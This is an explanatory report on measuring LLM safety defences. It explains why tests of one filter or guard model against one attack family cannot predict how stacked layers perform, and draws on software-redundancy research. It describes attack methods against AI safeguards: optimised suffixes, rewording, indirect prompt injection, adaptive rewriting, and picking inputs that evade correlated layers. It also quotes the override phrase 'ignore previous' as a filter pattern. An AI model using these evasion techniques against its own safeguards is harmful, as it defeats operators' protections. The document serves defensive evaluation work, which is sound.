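# Why tests of one defence against one kind of attack cannot show how stacked defences perform

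## What does a test of one defence against one kind of attack establish?

In computer security, a defence (or safeguard) is a mechanism meant to stop attacks on a system. Companies that offer chatbots based on large language models usually use more than one, because people keep trying to make these models produce things the company forbids, such as instructions for a weapon, another customer's data or the confidential text that configures the chatbot. But most research studies defences one at a time. An experimenter runs one kind of attack against one defence and reports how many attacks got through. That count doesn't measure how the defence will perform alongside others.

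Suppose a shop runs a chatbot and puts three defences around the language model that writes the replies. An input filter checks each incoming message and blocks text that looks abnormal, such as a long string of characters that no customer would type. Messages that pass go to a guard model, a second language model that only classifies requests as acceptable or not. The chat model then writes a reply, and an output check withholds it if it breaks the shop's rules. Several defences in a fixed order around one system form a stack, and each defence is a layer. The chat model also declines many harmful requests on its own, because its developer trained it to. In this literature, "undefended" means only that nobody has added a defence to the model.

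All three of the shop's defences work on text, but some others do not. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 41 papers on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes. Of these defences, 18 act on the text going in or out, 7 retrain the model or monitor its internal activity, and 16 restrict what an agent (a model that can operate other software) may do.

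Attacks can be grouped into families that work in the same way. In one family, the attacker rewords a forbidden request until it sounds innocent. In another, the attacker attaches an optimised suffix, a string that a search program has found to make refusals less likely. In a third, indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document that the chatbot will later retrieve, such as a product review, instead of messaging the chatbot directly. The shop's input filter checks customers' messages, so the planted instructions would not pass through it.

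### Counting successes and mistakes

Any test of a defence assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define it by the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals considered, and the conditions, such as whether the attacker has access to the model's internals. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot much like the shop's. Their attacker is an outsider who can use only the public chat window, may try as often as they like, and can slip text into the chatbot's document store through reviews or support tickets. Their threat model excludes optimised suffixes and poisoned training data.

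The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, that succeed under a stated budget. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, decides whether each response counts as a success. The term covers both shares, which can differ widely. If an attacker pursues 100 goals with ten tries each, and exactly one try works for each goal, the rate is 10 per cent of attempts and 100 per cent of goals.

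The number of queries allowed per goal matters as much. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent harmful requests, with no attack technique, to Vicuna, an older open model. On this same unchanged model, 58 per cent of the goals succeeded at least once with 5 queries per goal, 83 per cent with 15, 94 per cent with 36 and 98 per cent with 80.

Papers differ even in the denominator they use for the attack success rate. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts only the prompts that its filters failed to block. If a filter stops 99 of 100 attacks and the remaining one succeeds, the rate on this definition is 100 per cent, where most other papers would report 1 per cent.

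The other measure is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system blocks or declines to answer. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so neither rate means much without the other. On Rao and colleagues' test prompts, a simple text classifier blocked 96.5 per cent of attacks but also about 13 per cent of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, blocked only about 2 per cent of harmless prompts but stopped fewer than 5 per cent of attacks.

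### How layers combine

Any one layer in the shop's stack can block an attack, so an attack succeeds only if the input filter and the guard model pass it, the chat model complies, and the output check lets the reply out. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the same rule for its stack. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to stop. The layers' separate miss rates do not determine how often every layer misses the same attack.

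A single layer can turn a customer away by wrongly blocking a harmless request. If each of the shop's three layers wrongly blocks 2 in every 100 harmless requests, the shop loses 2 when all three block the same ones and 6 when their mistakes never overlap. The shop therefore turns away fewer customers when its layers share false alarms, but lets through more attacks when they share misses. In an illustrative calculation with assumed error rates, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, find that one input guardrail and one output guardrail together would wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

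### The anatomy of a single-defence study

To test the shop's input filter in the usual way, an experimenter would first measure how often attacks succeed against the chat model alone. They would take a set of harmful requests, often from a public benchmark, apply an attack from one family, and have a judge score the responses. They would then switch the filter on, change nothing else, and run the same attacks again. The main result is the drop in attack success. A careful experimenter would also run harmless requests to count false refusals.

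Part of a larger experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed is a clear example of such a test. They sent Vicuna 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. With no defence in place, 7 per cent of the plain requests succeeded, and 32 per cent succeeded when the same optimised suffix was added to the end of each. They then added a likelihood filter, which blocks text containing passages that a language model rates as very improbable, and set its threshold so that it blocked 1 per cent of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. With the filter in place, none of the requests with the suffix succeeded.

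The test shows that this filter, at this threshold and with no other defence added, cut the success rate of this suffix against Vicuna from 32 per cent to zero on these 100 requests, with one try at each and success decided by this judge. Only the filter changed, so the evidence that it caused the drop is very strong, but the result is established only under those conditions. Plain requests without the suffix succeeded 7 per cent of the time with or without the filter, so an attacker who met this filter would do better to leave the suffix out.

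Chouldechova and colleagues compare evidence from such a test to a clinical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one, nobody disputes the numbers for those patients. But calling the treatment better requires an inference about other patients and a judgement that three-year survival is the right thing to compare. Claiming that a defence "works" because attack success fell in a test requires the same two steps. Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend the analogy to combined defences, but separate trials of two drugs would not show what happens in a patient who takes both.

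The attacks used in a test are a sample, and often a narrow one. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), most evaluations run a fixed list of known attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks generated their attacks by automated optimisation, while tests of defences relied mainly on hand-written templates and similar manual methods. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the input, rightly treats an evaluation on a single attack surface as evidence about that surface only.

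### Why researchers test one defence at a time

Single-defence studies can still be good science, and the best argument for them is that they help show what each defence contributes. Suppose the shop tests its whole chatbot and finds that 3 attacks in 100 succeed. It cannot tell from that figure whether the guard model stopped the other 97 while the filter and the output check did nothing, or whether the chat model would have refused most of them anyway. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) criticises attack success rates for agents on the same grounds, because they count attacks that a defence stopped and attacks that the model refused as failures without distinguishing them. To learn which layer to pay for or repair, the shop needs tests that change one thing at a time.

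Another reason to test one defence at a time is that the results are easier to compare. Ahmed and colleagues say they kept their threat model narrow so that others could reproduce their results and compare them with earlier work. A difference between two filters' scores is meaningful if both face the same attacks on the same model with the same budget, but hard to interpret if each filter is tested inside a different stack. In practice the field falls well short of this consistency, and Luo and Han describe earlier studies as fragmented by inconsistent settings and definitions of attack success. That is a reason to run single-defence studies more carefully rather than to stop running them.

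Testing combinations of defences takes far more experiments than testing each defence alone. Luo and Han worked with 15 defences and 19 attacks. Testing each defence alone against each attack takes 285 experiments. Testing every possible subset of the 15 against each attack would take more than 600,000, even with the order of the layers and the target model fixed. Strong attacks add more computation, because the attacker has to run a new search against each defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search went through 30 generations of 24 candidate prompts for each harmful request, and they found that their guard model needed too much computation to run on every candidate. A researcher with a modest computing budget will therefore reasonably test a new filter on its own.

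### Defence in depth

Operators, meanwhile, follow the doctrine of defence in depth, which means placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could do, so that the harm is still prevented if some of them fail. The doctrine is much older than language models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, connect it to nuclear safety and to James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. They also note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

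Official advice also favours layered defences. In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that every current technique for managing AI risks is flawed, but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management and says that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

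People usually expect layers to help because they expect different defences to make different mistakes. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, says the mistakes of different guardrails are "likely to be uncorrelated". This is a reasonable expectation, since the shop's input filter looks for abnormal strings and its guard model classifies meaning, so a message that slips past one has no obvious reason to slip past the other. But the survey gives no measurement to support the expectation, and the case for layering depends on it. Dung and Mai observe that if all the techniques in a stack failed under exactly the same conditions, stacking them would add no protection. Outside AI, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, similarly warns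 that nobody can in general infer the combined effect of several barriers by counting them.

Until recently, there was very little research on how particular defences perform together. "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," Darapaneni and colleagues write. Luo and Han report that earlier studies evaluated defences only in isolation. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that nobody had checked, for any pair of safeguards around a language model, whether the two fail on different inputs. Authors have an interest in finding a gap that their own paper fills, so "rarely" is a fairer word than "never", but several groups working separately described the field in much the same way. Ahmed and colleagues, who make a similar complaint, did measure a three-layer stack. It lowered attack success from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, which was 27.3 percentage points better than the best single layer,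 while wrongly blocking 4.8 per cent of harmless inputs. This is evidence about one stack under one narrow threat model.

For most stacks in use, then, nobody has measured whether the layers miss the same attacks, whether adding one layer changes how well another works, or how often an attacker who targets the whole stack gets through.

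## Why can a stack's failure rate not be worked out from the failure rates of its layers?

Suppose the shop tests its input filter and its guard model separately on the same 1,000 attacks, and each misses 100. Anywhere from 0 to 100 attacks could get past both, depending on how many attacks both layers miss. The number is 0 if the guard model stops everything that the filter misses, and 100 if both miss the same attacks, in which case the guard model adds nothing. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 10 attacks, but this assumes a particular overlap, which can't be worked out from the rates alone.

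### The joint miss rate of two layers

If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same attacks, their joint miss rate, the share of attacks that both miss, lies between max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂). For example, if one layer misses 70 per cent of attacks and the other misses 60 per cent, the joint miss rate is at least 30 per cent, because the two rates add up to 130 per cent. It is at most 60 per cent, because the second layer misses no more than that.

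A correlation fixes where in this range it falls. Score each layer 1 on an attack it misses and 0 on an attack it stops. The first layer's average score is then p₁, and the variance of its scores is p₁(1 − p₁). The product of the two layers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so the joint miss rate equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on redundant software, give the identity in this form. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the failure correlation φ, and hence:

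joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, their joint miss rate is 1 per cent plus φ times 9 per cent, where φ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and the joint rate is 1 per cent. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, φ is 1 and the joint rate is 10 per cent. The lowest possible φ here is −1/9, which gives a joint rate of zero. Testing the layers separately measures their individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂, but not φ.

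Multiplying the layers' miss rates can underestimate the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the layers get better. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the true joint rate can be 10 per cent, ten times the product. If each misses 1 per cent, the joint rate can be 1 per cent, a hundred times the product of 0.01 per cent.

All of this assumes that both layers check the same attack in the same form. If the first layer rewrites the message, the second layer's own miss rate may change, which is a separate problem.

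### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers worked on this question long before language models had safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that two programs chosen independently can still tend to fail on the same inputs. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programs are drawn at random from that population, they fail independently on any particular input. On an input picked at random, the chance that both fail is the average of the squared difficulty, which equals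 the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero, and the failures are independent overall, only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who multiplies failure rates tacitly assumes this.

The same arithmetic applies to layers. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to catch and half are hard, and each layer misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. The share that gets past both layers is 0.04 per cent of easy attacks (0.02 × 0.02) and 3.24 per cent of hard ones (0.18 × 0.18), or 1.64 per cent of all attacks. Now suppose only a tenth of attacks are hard, but each layer misses 91 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, but 8.3 per cent of attacks get past both.

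Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the effect with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. Similarly, a message that has got past the shop's filter is more likely than a typical attack to be a hard one. In the second example above, 91 per cent of the filter's misses come from the hard tenth, so the guard model will miss about 83 per cent of what the filter lets through. In Littlewood's extreme case, a tenth of conditions defeat every pump and the rest defeat none, so a second pump is useless even though each pump on its own works nine times out of ten.

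How much this matters in practice depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on that, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under their model, a majority vote would need 17 versions to fail on fewer than one input in a billion, compared with 5 if the versions failed independently.

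### Forcing the layers to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all programs come from one population, so each input is equally difficult for every program. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two teams have to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance between the two patterns. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two teams' programs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

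The first example can be changed so that the filter misses 18 per cent of the attacks in one half and 2 per cent in the other, while the guard model misses 2 per cent in the first half and 18 per cent in the second. Both layers still miss 10 per cent overall, but the joint miss rate in each half is now 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 per cent. This is about a third of the 1 per cent expected if the layers failed independently.

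| Two layers, each missing 10% of attacks | Both miss | φ | Second layer's miss rate on attacks the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses never overlap | 0% | −0.11 | 0% |
| 2% and 18% halves, swapped between the layers | 0.36% | −0.07 | 3.6% |
| All attacks equally hard | 1% | 0 | 10% |
| 2% and 18% halves, the same for both layers | 1.64% | 0.07 | 16.4% |
| A tenth missed at 91%, the rest at 1%, by both layers | 8.3% | 0.81 | 83% |
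| Misses always overlap | 10% | 1 | 100% |

Some evidence suggests that negative dependence can happen. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on reactor-protection programs in which the dependence between pairs of faults ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the negative cases, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong together. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and thought positive correlation was likely even between programs written by different methods.

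A second layer that fails on different attacks from the first can still be a worse choice than one with the same weaknesses, if it misses too many attacks overall. Suppose one layer misses 2 per cent of one half of attacks and 18 per cent of the other, while a second layer misses 60 per cent of the first half and 20 per cent of the second. Their failures are negatively correlated, yet together they miss 2.4 per cent of attacks. If the second layer had the same miss rates as the first, the pair would miss 1.64 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about development methods, where adding a diverse but poor method can produce a worse pair than using the better method twice.

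The shop's filter and guard model look for different things, so they differ more than two programs written from one specification. The nearest engineering equivalent is functional diversity, as in a reactor with one shutdown channel that measures temperature and another that measures pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, argue that this is a good way to pursue reliability but not a reason to assume that the channels fail independently, because some situations are still likely to be difficult for the designers of both. Similarly, an attack that reads exactly like an ordinary customer's question would be hard for both of the shop's layers to detect.

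### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

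Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with more than one failure if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

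Programs written at different universities shared faults. Some of these faults came from the same misunderstanding of the mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results in a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson believed that the specification caused none of these faults.

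The tenfold excess may not apply to other systems. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. Bishop reports that critics disputed the use of students, and he thinks the task itself may be close to a worst case. The missile program combines many conditions with a logical "or", which hides a wrong intermediate result unless all the other conditions are false, so errors in different programs tend to appear on the same inputs. Redundancy also helped despite the shared failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

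Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same result when they gave the original specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. On a million inputs, two or more of these failed together in 429 cases, against about 115 expected under independence. Redundancy again helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, the sort of uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

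*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure dropped below 30 per cent. Programs from different models failed in more varied ways, as Littlewood and Miller's argument would suggest, but their failures were still far from independent.

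These experiments show that building programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. But they tested programs rather than safeguards, and mostly combined the programs by majority vote, whereas a single layer is enough to stop an attack on the shop. The value of φ for a filter and a guard model therefore has to be measured on safeguards.

### What φ leaves out

A measured φ is easy to misread when the two layers have different miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 1 per cent of attacks and the other 10 per cent. The most they can have in common is 1 per cent, when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. Putting that into the identity gives φ = 0.30, the highest value these two layers can reach. In general, if p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the ceiling is:

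maximum φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The correlation φ can reach 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. For these layers, a φ of 0.30 would mean that the weaker layer stops none of the attacks that get past the stronger one, though in most fields 0.30 would look like a weak correlation.

In Knight and Leveson's data, one of the Virginia programs failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and one of the California programs failed on 97. They failed together on 94, where fewer than one would be expected if their failures were independent. The Virginia program therefore failed on nearly every input that defeated the California program, yet φ for the pair is only 0.20, because the maximum for these two failure rates is 0.21. A reader given only the φ of 0.20, without the failure rates, could not tell that it was close to the maximum.

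With three layers, even complete information about every pair does not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose the filter, the guard model and the output check each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and every pair has exactly 10 misses in common, so φ = 0 for every pair. All three layers might miss the same 10 attacks, with each layer missing 90 others on its own. Or each pair might share a different 10, with each layer missing 80 on its own. The single and pairwise figures are the same in both cases, but 10 attacks get through the stack in the first and none in the second. If the three layers' misses were fully independent, the expected number would be 1.

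Eckhardt and Lee similarly objected to an earlier model that calculated a larger group's failure rate from the rates for pairs. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent difficulty that varies from input to input. Their own model shows how much the pattern of difficulty matters as layers are added. In the example where each layer misses 91 per cent of a hard tenth of attacks and 1 per cent of the rest, adding a third layer of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only from 8.3 to 7.5 per cent. Ten such layers would still miss 3.9 per cent of attacks, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates of 10 per cent would predict one miss in ten billion.

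### When the failures are deliberate

One objection to using this in security is that attackers choose their inputs. The missile programs failed on random radar data, but someone who wants something forbidden from the shop's chatbot picks each message on purpose, so it may seem wrong to describe their behaviour with probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that engineers once thought probability did not apply to software failures either. Engineers called these failures "systematic" because a faulty program fails every time it meets the same input in the same state. But nobody knew which inputs would arrive or where the faults were, so predictions about future failures had to be probabilistic. Deliberate attacks are similar. Even an attacker with a plan is unsure about the system. The owner knows the system better but is unsure what the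 attacker will do, so new kinds of intrusion arrive as a random process from the owner's point of view.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that intent matters in some ways. Attackers who find a hole may use it intensively until someone closes it, so the argument is mainly about the first successful intrusion. Littlewood and Strigini also say that extrapolating from past data is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments.

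Their reply is a convincing defence of using probabilities, but it doesn't make those probabilities stable. A joint miss rate is an average over some mix of attacks, and attackers can change the mix. In the earlier example of two layers with a joint miss rate of 8.3 per cent, an attacker who works out which tenth of attacks is hard to catch, and sends only those, gets past both layers 83 per cent of the time, even though neither layer has changed. When the half that is hard for one layer is easy for the other, the joint miss rate is 0.36 per cent in both halves, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

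This is a second reason to choose layers whose weaknesses differ. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for doing this deliberately, so that each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. The two detectors with the best individual scores are not necessarily the best pair, because the pair's performance also depends on how their failures are correlated.

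They recommend choosing a pair by measuring each detector's miss rate for each type of attack. If the two detectors fail independently within each type, multiplying their miss rates for each type and averaging the results gives the joint miss rate. That assumption may be wrong, but even then the joint miss rate within any type cannot exceed the smaller of the two detectors' rates. They complain that most published evaluations of intrusion detectors gave only an average over all attacks.

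Suppose the shop learns that its filter misses 2 per cent of attacks with optimised suffixes and 18 per cent of reworded requests, while its guard model misses 18 per cent of the suffix attacks and 2 per cent of the reworded requests. Then at most 2 per cent of either family, or of any mixture of the two, can get past both layers. This bound covers only attacks like those in the tests, and an attacker who searches within a family for the hardest examples to catch could get more through. But the shop can work it out without running the layers together, and the two overall miss rates give a looser bound of 10 per cent.

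## Does a good score against one kind of attack carry over to another?

The shop could work out that at most 2 per cent of attacks would get past both its layers because it knew how often each layer missed each family of attacks. Most studies of a defence report the miss rate for only one family, and the rate for another family can be very different.

A likelihood filter is the clearest case of a good score that does not carry over, because it stops attacks that contain improbable text and lets through those written in ordinary prose. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran one on four open chat models against twelve families of published attacks, with its threshold set to flag about 5 per cent of real users' harmless messages. On three of the models it flagged every prompt in one family that uses optimised suffixes, so a study of that family alone could have reported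 a perfect score. Its average over all twelve families on those models was only 21 to 25 per cent, which works out at 14 to 18 per cent for the other eleven.

The same suffixes had the opposite effect on MTK, a detector that monitors the chat model's internal activity instead of the text. On Llama-2, MTK flagged 94 per cent of 850 harmful requests without a suffix and 11 per cent with one. On Llama-3 the figures were 97 per cent and less than 1 per cent. An attacker who adds the suffix to get past MTK is likely to trigger the likelihood filter, so the two look like a good pair against this family of attacks, although you could not tell this from either detector's average score.

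Fixing a detector's weakness against one family of attacks can also weaken it against others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones that resembled the suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79 to 73 per cent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack itself from 44 to 32 per cent, and of the other families from 47 to under 10 per cent. A detector patched against a new attack therefore needs to be retested against the old ones.

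### When detection does carry over

Some detectors do work against kinds of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's confidential configuration text. The researchers trained AdvGuard on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected 99.98 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same goal and may have more in common than their methods suggest. The result is good evidence that performance carries over among leakage attacks, but not that it carries over to other attacks, such as requests for weapon instructions.

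Testing a detector on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on can overstate how well its score carries over to other attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The detector for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 in the usual test, which uses new prompts from the same datasets. A score of 1 means that every attack ranks above every harmless prompt, and 0.5 is chance. When Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

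A likely explanation is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6 per cent of the time. But removing 14 features that Fomin had classed as such shortcuts barely changed the results, so the cause of the gap is not settled.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

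All of these tests used attacks written before the test began. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or at least observes its responses, and adjusts the attack to it. Image-recognition researchers dealt with both adaptive attackers and several families of attack years before language models had safeguards. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier mislabel them.

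Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers to resist one of five types of alteration, then tested each classifier against 32 attacks covering all five. Training against strong elastic deformation, which bends the image, generally improved accuracy on strongly bent images and reduced it against every other type. Training against changes with a limited total size (the L₂ type) did carry over, and it protected classifiers against most other types better than training against the more common L∞ type, which limits the change to each pixel.

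In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a trade-off in defending a classifier against several types of attack at once. For most images, their models resisted either all the types or none, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, where some inputs are harder than others.

By 2020 nearly every new defence for image classifiers came with some adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and overcame them all. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

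One of the thirteen defences was a detector with two checks, much like a small stack. It rejected an image if random noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if the image was too hard to push into a different category. Other researchers had already beaten a defence similar to the first check, using images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, but the second check would have caught those. The detector's original evaluation used an attack that tried to satisfy four mathematical objectives at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one objective was outweighing the other three. They used a simpler search for images that passed both checks, and on a standard set of small images they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without any detections.

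*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models against attacks adapted to them. For most of the defences, the attack success rate reported earlier was near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

How much an adaptive attacker gains depends on what the defence does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptation for indirect prompt injection against agents, using a program that repeatedly rewrites the planted text with only each version's success or failure as feedback. The paper tests this program against ten defences and five models. PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise injected instructions, stopped all of the fixed injections on GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent succeeded after adaptation. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, and adaptive attacks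 made progress against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take and so doesn't need to recognise the attack.

### One control at a time

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tests which defences in an application deal with which threats, using four versions of a small server program that imitates a chatbot. The first had no defences. The second had only a filter that refused messages matching any of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous". The third had only budget limits: a cap on the length of replies, a single permitted model, and at most five requests per second from one address. The fourth had both sets of controls, required a login to reach the chatbot's tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

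An automated scanner sent 17 attack prompts and requests to each version. They covered five categories from a list of risks to language-model applications maintained by OWASP, a software-security community. The scanner counted findings, meaning pieces of evidence that an attack had worked, and one prompt could produce several. The counts were identical across ten repetitions.

| Threat category | No defences | Phrase filter only | Budget limits only | All controls |
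|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (getting the model to break its rules) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leakage of the configuration text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase filter eliminated the findings for jailbreaks and leakage but had no effect on the other three categories. Only the full set of controls dealt with excessive agency, because only that version required a login for the tools. The budget limits reduced findings to zero in four categories, though they were designed for only one of those, unbounded consumption. The other three fell to zero because the scanner sent its requests in quick succession from one address, so the rate limit cut off the later ones, whatever they contained. Maiorano warns that an operator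 who later raises the limit for heavy users would reopen a disclosure problem that nobody knew the limit was hiding.

Maiorano then tested whether the results held when the attacks were reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each of 60 attack prompts five times, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words. The phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20 per cent) and 5 of 100 reworded ones. For leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25 per cent) and none of the 40 rewordings. These samples are small, but the low block rate for the original jailbreaks is as damaging as the drop after rewording, because the same filter had removed every jailbreak finding in the scan, which used a smaller set of jailbreaks.

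The budget limits blocked at least 98 per cent of messages in an early run, again because the test sent them too fast. At a slower pace, they blocked none of the originals or rewordings. Maiorano concludes that a budget control resists rewording. That is plausible, since a cap on length works the same way whatever the words are, but this test is no evidence for it because the limits didn't block the originals either. The version with all the controls blocked 10 per cent of originals and 2 per cent of rewordings, the same as the phrase filter alone, because none of its other controls blocks a chat message for what it says.

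Putting a real Gemini model behind the same filter gave the same block rates, and Maiorano infers that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained one stock phrase, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. The targets in the main experiment were imitations, and the design cannot detect whether two controls help or hinder each other, as Maiorano acknowledges. The experiment does establish that a zero in one column can easily come from the way the test was run.

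### What a stack needs instead of one number per defence

Fomin tested two widely used Meta classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on the same prompts, grouped by type of attack. The formula from the previous section uses their detection rates to calculate the lowest and highest possible share of attacks that would get past both.

| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2 detects | LlamaGuard detects | Both miss |
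|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0 to 2.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 22.6 to 51.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 35.3 to 62.7% |
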